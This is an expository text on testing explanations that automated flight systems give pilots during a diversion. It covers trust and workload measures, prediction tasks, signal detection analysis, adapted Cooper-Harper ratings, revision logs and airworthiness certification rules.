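Trust ratings can be unstable. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured people's trust in two autonomous systems with a single question and again with a longer questionnaire. He excluded 27 of the 131 participants who had passed his attention checks because their answers on the two measures differed by two points or more out of ten. People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust each system more (correlations of 0.52 and 0.38). A pilot's rating after the run therefore partly reflects her existing attitude to technology, so the team should also ask about her trust before the first run.

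In the outdated-runway case, trust should fall once the controller has given the pilot the new length.

For workload, many teams use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar burdens. Brighton and Klaus (2023), writing about cockpit evaluation, count it among the widely accepted industry standards but note that some of these have recognised shortcomings. The rating covers dealing with the engine and the radio as well as the message, so the team can only estimate the message's share by comparing the two groups. Even then, a lower rating might mean that pilots had stopped checking.

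### Prediction and awareness

A prediction question tests a pilot's mental model more directly. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used such questions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They recruited 120 people online to watch a software agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. Some saw no explanation, some saw which variable an action would affect, and the rest saw one of two explanations that traced how the action would lead to the agent's goal. Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

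Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16. People without explanations averaged 8.5, and people with the simpler goal-based explanations averaged 10.9 (p = 0.006). But the two groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in the agent or in how well they thought they understood it, so a team that relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

The scoring suits a cockpit because it penalises a confident mistake more than an admission of doubt. The best questions about the diversion change one fact. The message gives the required length as 1,900 metres, so a pilot who thinks the aircraft would still fly past a runway of 2,000 metres hasn't understood the reason. Another question should use a case the pilot hasn't seen, such as a crosswind at the farther airport. Madumal and colleagues found that people did slightly worse on new behaviour.

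A pilot can predict what the software will do and still make a bad decision. She might know exactly how it uses its database and correctly predict that it will fly past the lengthened runway, but still accept the diversion because she doesn't know about the building work.

The team can also ask pilots to give the reason in their own words, but it has to decide beforehand what counts as correct. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of how game-playing agents behaved. The explanations mostly referred to a future action that the current one would make possible. A pilot might say, "It's going there so that we can stop on one engine." She may have understood everything, but a scorer looking for the words "nearer runway" would mark her wrong. Asking her "Why not the nearer airport?" would show whether she understood.

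Situation awareness is a pilot's grasp of what is happening around her and what is likely to happen next. The team tests it by pausing the simulator, blanking the displays and asking about the aircraft's position, its fuel or the weather ahead. This can show whether a long message drew her attention away from everything else, but not whether she would have acted on what she knew. The questions can also hint at what matters. If the team asks about the nearer runway's length before she decides, she will guess that the length is important, so the team has to ask that question afterwards.

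A controller can ask the pilot how much fuel she has left and what she intends to do, even though a real flight can't be paused. Pilots expect these calls, but each one adds to the workload the team is trying to measure.

### Accepting or rejecting a learned agent

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) asked eighteen people to judge whether an automated game player should be accepted as useful. The participants, whose occupations the paper doesn't give, watched three learned agents play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points along a grid of lines and avoids enemies.

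One group saw only the game. The other also saw a graph, with a written interpretation, of how accurately the agent estimated its future score and how far the game had moved from the agent's training. Panels beside the game showed how well the agent would have played in a slightly different situation.

On five-point scales, acceptance averaged 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without (p = 0.03), while trust averaged 3.32 with them and 2.60 without (p = 0.058). Only the difference in acceptance is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although Druce and colleagues describe both as significant in their summary.

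Even that result doesn't show that more people would accept the agent, because the acceptance items were about the interface, such as whether it would help a person understand how the agent would perform in different conditions. Someone could give the interface the highest rating because they had learned from it that the agent was useless.

When the researchers removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent played much worse on average. It had apparently learned to use the enemies as cues for its moves. A good explanation should have made people trust the agent less in unfamiliar situations, but the questionnaire measured only overall trust, so the rise in trust could have been a mistake. The group with explanations did only slightly better on a prediction task, and the result was inconclusive.

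The comparison has other weaknesses. The explanation group received about 15 minutes of extra training, while the other group's training took less than five minutes, and every questionnaire item was worded positively. The graph also required playing each game to the end to get the real score, so a pilot couldn't be shown the same explanation in a cockpit before making a decision. A team could borrow the idea of asking people to accept or reject a system, but it should count their decisions and check them against whether the system should have been accepted.

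### Comparing the choice with an alternative

Winikoff's study tested contrastive explanations, the kind that answer the pilot's question, "Why not the nearer airport?" The study covered agents that choose plans based on their goals and their beliefs about the world. A full explanation gives everything relevant to a choice, while a contrastive one gives only what explains the choice over a particular alternative. In his example of an agent that fetches coffee, explaining why it picked up its own staff card takes six facts and preferences, while explaining why it didn't borrow a colleague's card takes two.

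One study analysed answers from 104 adults, recruited online, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Each system had three scenarios, and each person saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions.

People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. But trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations for both systems, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of five, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for full explanations. A team that let pilots vote on the wording might therefore choose the version that leads to less trust.

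In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce confidence when they are too long or complex.

He describes the systems as trustworthy, so he could treat higher trust as an improvement. He didn't test whether a contrastive explanation would also make people trust a system that was wrong. The participants read about pancakes and rescues at their own pace, most of them were under 35, and none had to act, so we can infer little from the size of the effects about how pilots with a failing engine would respond.

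One of his explanations for the mixed preferences is more useful to a test team, namely that a contrastive explanation works only if it rejects the alternative the reader had in mind. In one pancake scenario, the text explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. A pilot who wants to continue to her destination will learn just as little from a message about why the aircraft rejected the nearer runway. If the team has asked pilots beforehand where they would divert, it can separately score the cases where the message addresses the wrong alternative.

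### Counting sound and unsound acceptances

Response time is easy to record but can be misleading, because a fast response can be wrong. In the outdated-runway case, a pilot who accepts after eight seconds has made a mistake, while one who takes 70 seconds because she called the controller has done what the team hoped for. The team should check whether pilots made the correct decision before the deadline, and give no extra credit for deciding sooner.

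Reliance is the measure closest to what the safety case needs. In each group, 40 pilots received two sound recommendations and one unsound one, which makes 80 sound and 40 unsound. Suppose these were the results:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound diversions accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Unsound diversions accepted | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
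| Correct decisions | 84 of 120 (70%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |

Pilots made 12 more correct acceptances and eight more unsafe ones, so correct decisions rose by three percentage points overall. That total doesn't show that unsafe acceptance rose by 20 percentage points.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study judgements, can separate two possible effects of the message. It might help pilots tell good diversions from bad ones, and it might make them readier to say yes to both. If $H$ is the share of sound diversions that pilots accept and $F$ is the share of unsound ones, then sensitivity $d'$ and bias $c$ are

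$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher $d'$ means pilots discriminate better. A $c$ below zero means they lean towards accepting.

Without the explanation, $z(0.80)=0.84$ and $z(0.50)=0$, so sensitivity is 0.84 and bias is −0.42. With it, $z(0.95)=1.64$ and $z(0.70)=0.52$, so sensitivity rises to 1.12, but bias moves to −1.08. The message helped the pilots tell sound diversions from unsound ones, but it also made them much more inclined to accept both. If they had gained the same sensitivity without becoming less cautious, they would have accepted about 67 sound diversions and 18 unsound ones, which is more sound diversions and fewer unsound ones than the group without the message accepted.

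A team that looked only at sensitivity would therefore pass a message that makes pilots worse at catching bad diversions. Overall accuracy is no more reliable, because it depends on how many unsound cases the trial includes, and the message scores better when they are rarer. Suppose one diversion in 100 is unsound in service and the acceptance rates stay the same. Over 10,000 diversions, the message would raise correct decisions from about 80% to 94%, but it would also raise unsafe acceptances from 50 to 70.

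The pass rule therefore needs a separate limit on how often pilots accept bad diversions. If the safety case relies on the pilot to catch bad diversions, accepting good ones faster can't make up for missing more bad ones.

Wrong rejections need a limit too. A pilot who rejects the sound diversion will try to land on a runway 300 metres too short, which could easily be worse than spending six extra minutes in the air. The limit for each type of error should reflect how serious that error would be on the aircraft being tested.

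The team also has to decide whether a message passes when the evidence is inconclusive. With 40 pilots in each group, the rise from 20 unsafe acceptances to 28 gives a p-value of about 0.07, so this message passes if the rule rejects only statistically significant increases. The rule should instead require evidence that unsafe acceptance is low.

### The Cooper-Harper rating

Counting decisions doesn't measure how hard the pilots worked to reach them. Test pilots have a well-established way of rating this effort for aircraft handling, which Cooper and Harper (1969) set out in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*. They pointed out that a skilled pilot can get much the same performance from a poor aircraft as from a good one by working harder, which leaves less capacity for anything else. Measurements of the flight path alone could miss this extra work.

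The pilot flies a defined task and answers up to three questions:

- Is the aircraft controllable? If not, she rates it 10.
- Can she achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, she rates it 7, 8 or 9.
- Is it satisfactory without improvement? If not, she rates it 4, 5 or 6. If it is, she rates it 1, 2 or 3.

The team defines "adequate" for each task. For a landing, it might set a maximum distance from the intended touchdown point. Within each group of ratings, the pilot picks one based on how much she had to compensate, meaning how much extra effort and attention she spent making up for the aircraft's faults. A 4 means moderate compensation and a 6 means extensive compensation.

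Cooper and Harper discouraged ratings of 3½, 6½ and 9½, because those ratings let the pilot avoid the most important decisions. They also wanted the pilot to rate the aircraft on the spot and explain the rating, since a number alone doesn't help an engineer find the fault.

*Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2008) adapts the tree for people who control drones and ground robots from a screen. The adapted tree's questions cover whether the operator can complete the task safely, whether the display helps, and, where relevant, whether it supports replanning. Each rating from 3 to 10 stands for a type of fault. A display that lacks critical information gets a 10, one that scatters related information gets a 6, and one that gives no sense of uncertainty gets a 4.

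*Modified Cooper Harper scales for assessing unmanned vehicle displays* (Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of the scale with 60 people, with an average age of about 21, who had operated a simulated drone or a team of search robots. Those who rarely or never misused the interface had about six times the odds of giving it a better rating, compared with those who misused it more often. This suggests that the ratings reflected real difficulty. Most participants (86%) thought the scale had helped them identify faults, and 32% said they couldn't have done so without it. Versions written for a particular mission brought no major extra benefit.

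Adapting the scale to explanations also requires someone other than the pilot to answer the first question. A pilot can feel an aircraft going out of control, but she can't tell that a clear and persuasive message has misled her. The version below is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

| Who answers | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test team, from the recording | Did the message help to cause a wrong decision? | If yes, 10. Otherwise go on. |
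| Pilot | Could you decide in time from the message, with a tolerable workload? | If no, 7 for slightly late, 8 for much too late, 9 for a guess. Otherwise go on. |
| Pilot | Is the message good enough without improvement? | If no, 4 for a minor annoyance, 5 if you had to reread it, 6 if it took nearly all your attention. If yes, 3 for fair, 2 for good, 1 for excellent. |

The pilot should give her answers before she learns whether the diversion was sound. Suppose she rates the runway message 2, and the recording shows her saying that she flew on because the nearer runway was only 1,600 metres long. The team's rating is 10. The team should keep both numbers, because a message that misleads pilots who rate it highly is more dangerous than one that confuses them.

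### Preference or safety fault

"I'd rather have the runway length in feet" sounds like a preference. Whether it is one depends on what happened in the run. A deficiency report might read:

> The pilot asked the controller for the length of the nearer runway and was told 6,900 feet. The message gave the required length as 1,900 metres. She wrongly converted 6,900 feet to about 1,800 metres, decided the runway was too short, and flew on. In service, this mistake would keep a crew with a failing engine in the air for six extra minutes. The message needs to be corrected before the next trial.

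In fact, 6,900 feet is about 2,100 metres, so she could have landed there. If the controller had given the length in metres and she had compared the figures easily, the same complaint would be a preference. The report would note that it had no effect on her decision or workload, and the engineers could deal with it when they next changed the display.

Donmez and colleagues rate minor preferences about fonts and colours 2 on their scale, which counts as acceptable. That is a sensible default, but a colour that makes a usable runway look dangerous can matter a great deal. They rate a display that gives no sense of uncertainty 4, which could be far too mild for a message that doesn't show how old its runway data is. The team should set the urgency according to what the fault could cause on this flight, even if that type of fault sounds trivial.

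Test pilots can also report faults that didn't affect them, such as a conversion they got right but a tired crew might get wrong. The report should describe these as suspected safety faults until line pilots have tried the message.

### When testers disagree

Suppose five test pilots rate the message 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9. The mean is 3.8, which suggests a minor annoyance, although none of the five described one. Cooper and Harper accepted that their scale ranks ratings but that its steps may not be equal, and they warned engineers against relying entirely on arithmetic that assumes they are. The team should report all five ratings and find out why the fifth pilot gave a 9.

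The testers may have been rating different things. Cooper and Harper usually traced large disagreements to incomplete planning. They describe an airline pilot who rated some versions of an airliner 5 or 6 (tolerable) on the landing approach, but later said that his airline wouldn't accept anything worse than 4½. He had rated the aircraft as a pilot, then described what management would be willing to buy.

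When test pilots score an aircraft's explanation of a diversion, one might rate the wording while another rates the decision to divert. A pilot who thinks the aircraft should have turned back may give a low score to a clear account of why it didn't. Asking about the message and the decision separately would prevent this. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* calls for repeatable tasks and an explicit statement of what the pilot must accomplish, and a trial of explanations needs both.

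Even in a well-planned trial, some ratings will disagree because pilots differ. Cooper and Harper recommended that each pilot normally rate an aircraft by her own skill and training, and that the team use pilots with different backgrounds to learn about differences in skill. If the four low ratings came from pilots who normally work in metres and the 9 came from one who works in feet, the 9 may represent half the eventual users, and deciding by majority would discard the trial's most useful result.

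### One serious finding

A single finding should outweigh good averages when the message helped cause a dangerous decision, the same circumstances could arise in service, and nothing else on the aircraft would reliably catch the mistake. The pilot who converted feet wrongly showed that this can happen. The problem is less likely to be common because the other 39 pilots were satisfied, but it still exists.

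A stricter rule that failed the message after any unsafe acceptance would give companies a reason to test as few pilots as possible, because small trials are likely to miss rare mistakes.

It would be fairer to investigate every unsafe acceptance. If the screen froze or the controller read out the wrong length, the team can discard the run and explain why. If the investigators find a fault in the message, the message fails until the engineers correct it, regardless of the averages. If they can't find a cause, the acceptance counts towards the numerical limit. People who didn't design the message should make these judgements, since its designers will find it easy to blame the pilot.

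The team should write the whole rule before the first run. For this trial, again with invented limits, the message might pass only if:

- no confirmed safety fault remains uncorrected;
- at most two of the 40 pilots who see the message accept the unsound diversion, and no more than in the group without it;
- those pilots reject at most four of the 80 sound diversions;
- at least 36 of the 40 name the reason for their first diversion and decide within two minutes.

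Forty pilots give only a rough estimate of the true rate, so the limit of two is less strict than it looks. Satisfaction and trust aren't in the rule because a misleading message could score high on either. They still help explain why pilots behaved as they did.

In the results above, pilots rejected four of the 80 sound diversions, so the message just meets the limit for such rejections. It fails on unsafe acceptance, because 28 pilots accepted the bad diversion and the limit is two. Removing the message wouldn't solve the problem, since 20 of the 40 pilots who never saw it also accepted the bad diversion. Until the team finds a way to reduce unsafe acceptance, the safety case can't rely on the pilot to catch an outdated runway length.

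## Revising the explanation and testing it again

The team needs to know why a message failed before editing it. In the runway message's trial, 28 of the 40 pilots who saw it accepted the bad diversion, so the message failed. Rewording it would not fix the problem, because the message gave the software's real reason, and that reason was based on an out-of-date runway length.

A revision has five steps:

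1. Sort the findings by cause.
2. Choose a change that deals with the cause.
3. Check that the new message still gives the software's real reason.
4. Repeat the test points that failed, and any others the change could affect.
5. Test the new version on pilots who have never seen the old one.

The team can repeat the failed test points with some of the original pilots, who already know that the runway was longer than the message claimed. If these pilots still accept the bad diversion, the change has failed, and the team has found out with little effort. If they reject it, they may only be remembering the last trial, so the team also needs new pilots.

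Some test points that passed also need repeating, because a warning that makes pilots more suspicious may lead them to reject sound diversions. The old message had already led to four wrong rejections out of 80, the most allowed.

### Finding the cause of a complaint

A pilot who says "I don't see why it did that" could be describing any of these problems:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
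| Poor decision | Experts with the correct facts and plenty of time would have gone to the other airport | Correct the software or its data |
| Unfaithful reason | Tests in the simulator show that something else determined the choice | Correct the way the system produces the message |
| Missing context | The pilot understands as soon as she gets one more fact | Add the fact, and perhaps remove a less useful one |
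| Bad timing | The pilot understands the same message when the simulator is paused | Show it earlier, shorten it or delay the turn |
| Lack of training | The pilot understands once someone explains how to read the message | Improve the training, or change the message if the problem returns |

The team should first check whether the aircraft made a poor decision. To do this, they should give a few experienced pilots who haven't seen the message the full facts, including the correct runway length, and ask where they would go. If most of them choose the nearer airport, the pilot who complained was right, and a clearer message might only make a bad diversion easier to accept. Engineers should then repeat the intervention tests to find out whether the aircraft diverted for the reason it stated.

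If the decision was sound and the reason was faithful, the team can pause the simulator and let the pilot read the message again. If she now understands it, she probably lacked time at first. If she doesn't, the team tells her one more fact, such as that the required length allows for the failed engine. If that doesn't help, someone explains how to read the message. The team has to do all of this before she learns whether the diversion was sound, because afterwards the reason may seem obvious.

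This procedure only suggests a cause, because a pilot who gets an extra fact has also had another minute to think. The team can confirm that the fact was missing by adding it to the message and testing the longer version on other pilots at full speed.

A lack of training convincingly explains why pilots misread a message only if trained pilots still read it correctly months later, when they are tired and busy. If they don't, the message is too hard to remember how to use. Blaming training is tempting because nobody then has to change the software.

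*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints of several of these kinds. Air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. One program, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together. The display highlighted the traffic that each program identified as possibly getting in the way of a selected aircraft.

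Hawk highlighted one aircraft because a faster one behind might catch up with it. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, too little to matter. The highlighting seems to have represented Hawk's assessment correctly, so the change was needed in Hawk's rules. Removing the highlighting would have made the display look more sensible but left Hawk just as overcautious.

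Hawk also kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have allowed to resume its own navigation. The controllers called this "over controlling", so they would probably have objected even if they had known the reason, although their comment "we don't understand why it's still being vectored" sounds like a request for an explanation.

The pilots had a different complaint about Falcon, which displayed its plans for all the flights. They found this useful but "a lot to interpret". A simpler display might solve that. But giving Hawk the same neat lines to make it easier to follow would be a mistake, because Hawk works out only one instruction at a time and has no plan beyond that to show.

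The controllers also became more negative when a program repeated a mistake, so a test team should be cautious about low ratings late in a session, which may reflect irritation with earlier decisions. Procter and colleagues present these findings as preliminary, and they haven't yet reported a revised display or a second test.

### What happened when teams made changes

DLR has documented several rounds of revision to its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), described as a demonstrator in DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*. According to Würfel and Flemisch's *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (2024), the process began with interviews in which pilots said that they might not understand the system's results, or that interpreting them might take too much effort. The team then asked users to try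 a clickable mock-up with simulated results, and reworked its design based on their feedback.

The team decided to show pilots selected information from the system's calculations and let them infer the reasons for its decisions themselves. This makes good use of what pilots know, but they may infer a better reason than the real one, such as runway length when the software favoured a maintenance base.

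*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extended IPAS to normal flight. The extended system monitors the route and the destination, and warns the crew about problems such as a strong crosswind. Ternus showed early designs to two or three people at a time, including pilots, then tested the result with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator.

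| Early objection | Change | Result with the 18 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Once a message was open, its category (information, notification or warning) wasn't obvious | Ternus added the category's icon to the message | All but one found the categories clear |
| A tester didn't realise that clicking on a message opened a longer explanation | She added a line of instructions | Several pilots still didn't realise this, or forgot |
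| Testers didn't recognise the button for a close-up view of the route | She replaced it with an icon | Ten pilots said the close-up view wasn't helpful |
| A tester looked for the destination's alternate airports on the wrong page | None, for lack of time | Other pilots looked there too |

The line of instructions seemed a reasonable fix, and without the larger trial Ternus might have considered the problem solved. The failure also affected her main comparison. Nine of the pilots had the extra explanation pages and nine didn't, but two of those who had them didn't use the page that explained messages until the second flight, after a reminder, so their first flight hardly tested the explanations.

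On the second flight, pilots with the extra pages agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system appropriately (3.78 out of 5, compared with 2.67). This was the only significant difference between the groups on the trust questionnaires. Ternus (2026) concludes in a later poster on IPAS, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, that more transparency doesn't necessarily increase trust but helps pilots judge whether their trust is appropriate.

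The 2024 trial supports only the weaker conclusion that the pilots felt better able to judge. All its measures relied on what pilots said about themselves, and the scenarios didn't test whether they would reject bad advice. Ternus and her advisers also wrote the system's messages by hand, without real software, so the trial couldn't test whether the explanations would misstate such software's reasons. She recommended further changes, including links from each message to the original data, but didn't test them in the thesis.

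Pilots with the extra pages appreciated being told where the data came from, and most pilots in both groups wanted more explanation. People supervising several aircraft may need less. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) revised the explanations given to someone supervising four search drones. These drones act on their own, for example by flying lower and slower in mist or following a person they have detected.

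In the first round, 26 students watched recordings of the drones, and 83% of them couldn't understand or check everything when several events happened at once. The researchers made four changes:

- They put the video frames that led to a detection in the same box as the explanation.
- They placed a short note next to each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response.
- They made an icon blink when a drone needed manual control.
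- They showed the detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low.

They tested the new design with 78 people recruited online, who each watched one video, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online participants given brief explanations understood both, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. This suggests that cutting detail helped, but only about 16 online participants watched each video, so the difference is two or three people.

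Hiding details when the drone is confident is riskier. In one video, a drone confidently reported mist that wasn't there, so the display left out the detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. In another, five of the seven believed a false report that a drone had found a person. The drone's confidence is a poor guide to how much evidence to show, because a supervisor especially needs the evidence when the drone is confident but wrong.

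Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later recommended that the amount of detail should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do, but they hadn't tested this. They also concluded that explanations had made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. Their trial can't show this, because everyone in it saw explanations. It also can't show how much the revision improved the display, because the new participants never used the old version.

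In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) cut detail in a different way. Their assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante airport. They started from a model with six levels of information, ranging from a ten-second summary to data that would take more than an hour to read. After a session with controllers, they removed the levels that weren't needed.

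Four levels remain. Controllers can take in an overview of the traffic in under five seconds and a short explanation in under ten. The data behind a change takes up to a minute to read, and a log for use after the shift takes up to five minutes. Controllers can therefore read more when traffic is light.

The team considered several wordings for the short explanation and chose the simplest, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. If two aircraft swap places, the text also shows which one now goes first. This is quick to read, but it omits the reason for the change, such as an arriving aircraft changing speed or a departing one starting its engines. The controller has to click for more detail to see the reason, and several pilots in Ternus's trial didn't think to do that.

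Venditti and colleagues based these changes on early sessions with simple prototypes and planned to test a more realistic version at the end of 2025.

### How revision goes wrong

A team with a small panel of testers can easily end up designing for those testers' personal tastes. Ternus asked her 18 pilots when a new message should make a sound. Eight wanted a sound only for warnings, six for notifications and warnings, one for every message, and three for none. If she had asked only three of these pilots, chosen at random, there was about a 15% chance that none of them would have held the most common view.

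The pilots also disagreed about text and graphics. Two thought there was a lot of text, while others thought the text was necessary. One liked the drawing of the crosswind, and another wanted the crosswind shown conventionally. When preferences differ like this, a team should choose the version that leads to better decisions.

A revision can also make a message more persuasive without making it more accurate. Suppose the team replaces the runway figures with "Nearer runway dangerously short. Farther airport verified safe." Pilots would probably accept more diversions, both sound and unsound, and would no longer have a figure to check with the controller. The message would also be false if nobody had verified that the farther airport was safe.

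To guard against this, the team can require every edit to correct an error, add a useful fact or make an existing fact easier to find. The unsound test point then shows whether the edit has made pilots too willing to accept.

An explanation can become wrong when the system it describes changes. In the Alicante assistant, a trained model predicts when aircraft will land, another program works out the best order, and separate rules produce the explanations. If engineers changed what the ordering program takes into account but left the rules alone, controllers would see the same explanations as before, which might no longer match how the system chose the order.

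The team should record which versions of the software and message it tested together, and repeat the checks for faithfulness when either changes. It needs to test with pilots again if the change affects the wording, the timing or the airports that the aircraft chooses. Correcting the spacing between two words probably doesn't justify another trial. Whether an authority has to approve the change is a separate question.

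### Showing people what an update changed

When an update changes which airports the aircraft chooses, pilots need to learn how it now behaves. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways to show this in a simple computer game. They analysed results from 280 people recruited online, who watched a software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava. The participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers used the corrections to choose an updated version, which could be better or worse than the old one.

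One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the largest difference correctly kept the old version 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The two groups were about equally satisfied (4.90 and 4.98), so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the benefit of seeing the largest difference.

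People who saw the board they had corrected were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. Similarly, a team that repeats only the failed test point may learn that the aircraft now handles the lengthened runway correctly, but not that it has become worse at choosing between airports in a crosswind.

Engineers could instead run the old and new software through a library of recorded diversions and show pilots the cases where the aircraft now goes somewhere else. They would need experts to judge which differences matter, because diversions have no agreed score like the game's. They should also show both the largest improvement and the largest deterioration, since a single extreme case could make an update look bad even if it was better almost everywhere else.

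The participants weren't pilots, and the study used a game with coloured balls, which is far simpler than diverting an aircraft. The result is a good reason to try the method with pilots, but it doesn't show how many bad updates pilots would catch.

### A revision log for the engine failure

The log below follows the outdated-runway finding until the team closes it. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Evidence | Decision |
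|---|---|---|
| Finding | 28 of 40 pilots accepted the bad diversion. Of these, 22 never questioned the runway length, five meant to ask the controller but ran out of time, and one converted feet to metres wrongly. | Correct before the next trial. |
| Cause | Experts who knew the correct length chose the nearer airport. Tests confirmed that runway length was the software's real reason. The data were two months old, so the message showed no date. | Treat this as a poor decision caused by old data, with missing context in the message. Record the conversion error as a separate fault. |
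| Change | One designer proposed "Nearer runway dangerously short" in red. It added no facts. | Reject the red text. Make the software read runway notices before it chooses an airport. Show lengths in metres and feet, and always show the date of the data. |
| Faithfulness check | Engineers had also added a safety margin, so the software now required 2,000 metres. The message still said 1,900. | Correct the message and repeat the check. It passes in all 200 simulated diversions. |
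| Repeat of the failed test point | With the notice available, the aircraft chose the nearer airport. With the notice missing, two of six pilots from the first trial still accepted the bad diversion. Both thought that two-month-old data were recent enough. | When the software has received no notices that day, add "Length unconfirmed, ask controller". |
| Second check and repeat | The warning appeared in every simulated run without notices and in none with them. The same six pilots all asked the controller and rejected the diversion. | Continue, but don't count these pilots towards the pass. |
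| New pilots | The team tested 80 new line pilots, half of them with the message. One sound diversion also carried the warning, so that pilots couldn't treat it as a signal to reject. With the message, one of 40 accepted the bad diversion, compared with 21 of 40 without it. Pilots with the message rejected three of 80 sound diversions, and 37 of the 40 gave the right reason for their first diversion and decided in time. | Investigate the one unsafe acceptance. The investigators find no fault in the message, so it counts towards the limit of two. The message passes. |
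| Full simulator | Five new crews also had to run the engine checklist and use the radio. All of them asked for the length and decided within two minutes. | Accept the timing, while noting that five crews can't rule out a rare problem. |
| Closure | The team has corrected both faults and met every limit it set before the first trial. | Close the finding for this version of the software and message. Reopen it if either changes or if a pilot reports the same mistake in service. |

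When there are no notices, the first line of the final message is "Needs 2,000 m (6,600 ft) on one engine in the wet, has 1,600 m (5,200 ft)." The date of the runway data and the instruction to ask the controller appear below it. When converting to feet, the engineers rounded the required length up and the available length down so that rounding could never make a short runway look long enough.

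## What the results count for in certification

The revised message met every limit the team had set, but an authority decides whether it is acceptable on an aircraft by checking the aircraft against the authority's airworthiness rules. The rules in force for large aeroplanes don't require an automated system to explain its decisions, so the team's results count only where they help show compliance with rules written for cockpit equipment in general.

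### The rule for cockpit equipment

Certification starts from a system's intended function, which is what the manufacturer says the system is for. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires each item of equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to that function, so what the manufacturer has to prove depends on how it describes the function. If it describes the message as "supplementary information about the diversion", it has little to prove, but it can't claim in its safety case that pilots will use the message to catch bad diversions. If it writes that the message "enables the pilot to decide within two minutes whether to reject the diversion", it can make that claim, but it has to show that pilots can decide in that time.

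The certification rule that comes closest to covering an aircraft's explanations is 25.1302, which EASA adopted in 2007 and the FAA in 2013. The US version, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the manufacturer to show that qualified crews trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended function. The table applies each paragraph of the rule to the diversion message.

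| Paragraph | Requirement | Evidence that trials with pilots could supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The crew has the controls and information the task needs | Pilots decide without opening another page |
| (b)(1) | Information is clear and unambiguous, with suitable precision | Pilots compare the runway lengths correctly in metres or feet |
| (b)(2) | The crew can reach and use it as quickly as the task demands | Crews decide within two minutes while running the checklist |
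| (b)(3) | The crew knows the effects of its own actions, where safety depends on it | A pilot who stops the turn can say where the aircraft will now go |
| (c)(1) | The equipment's behaviour is predictable and unambiguous | Pilots predict where the aircraft would go if the nearer runway were longer |
| (c)(2) | The crew can intervene in a way that suits the task | Pilots who reject the diversion stop the turn in time |
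| (d) | The crew can manage the errors that are likely in service | A pilot who has wrongly accepted the diversion finds out while she can still turn back |

The team has evidence for most of these rows but not for the last, which is whether pilots recover from a wrong acceptance. It scored the trials only up to the pilot's first decision, so it would have to review the recordings or run more trials to find out.

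Paragraph (c)(1) applies to what the equipment does, so a good message can't make up for erratic behaviour. If the aircraft turns toward a different airport each time the wind shifts by a knot, an accurate reason for each turn won't make the next one predictable. The crew's understanding still matters, because Jetwhine (2019), an aviation blog, describes the FAA's idea of operationally relevant behaviour as the combined effect of the system's logic, controls and displayed information, and the crew's awareness of what the system is doing. A message that helps pilots predict the next diversion would be useful evidence under this paragraph.

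### When a pilot trial earns credit

Pilot evaluations already serve as evidence under this rule. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a circular on complying with the rule, lists flight test pilots among its intended readers. An evaluation receives "certification credit" if the authority agrees during planning that the evaluation will be part of the demonstration of compliance. EASA uses the same term and adds that the authority gives credit once it has received and accepted the data, which then become part of the permanent record.

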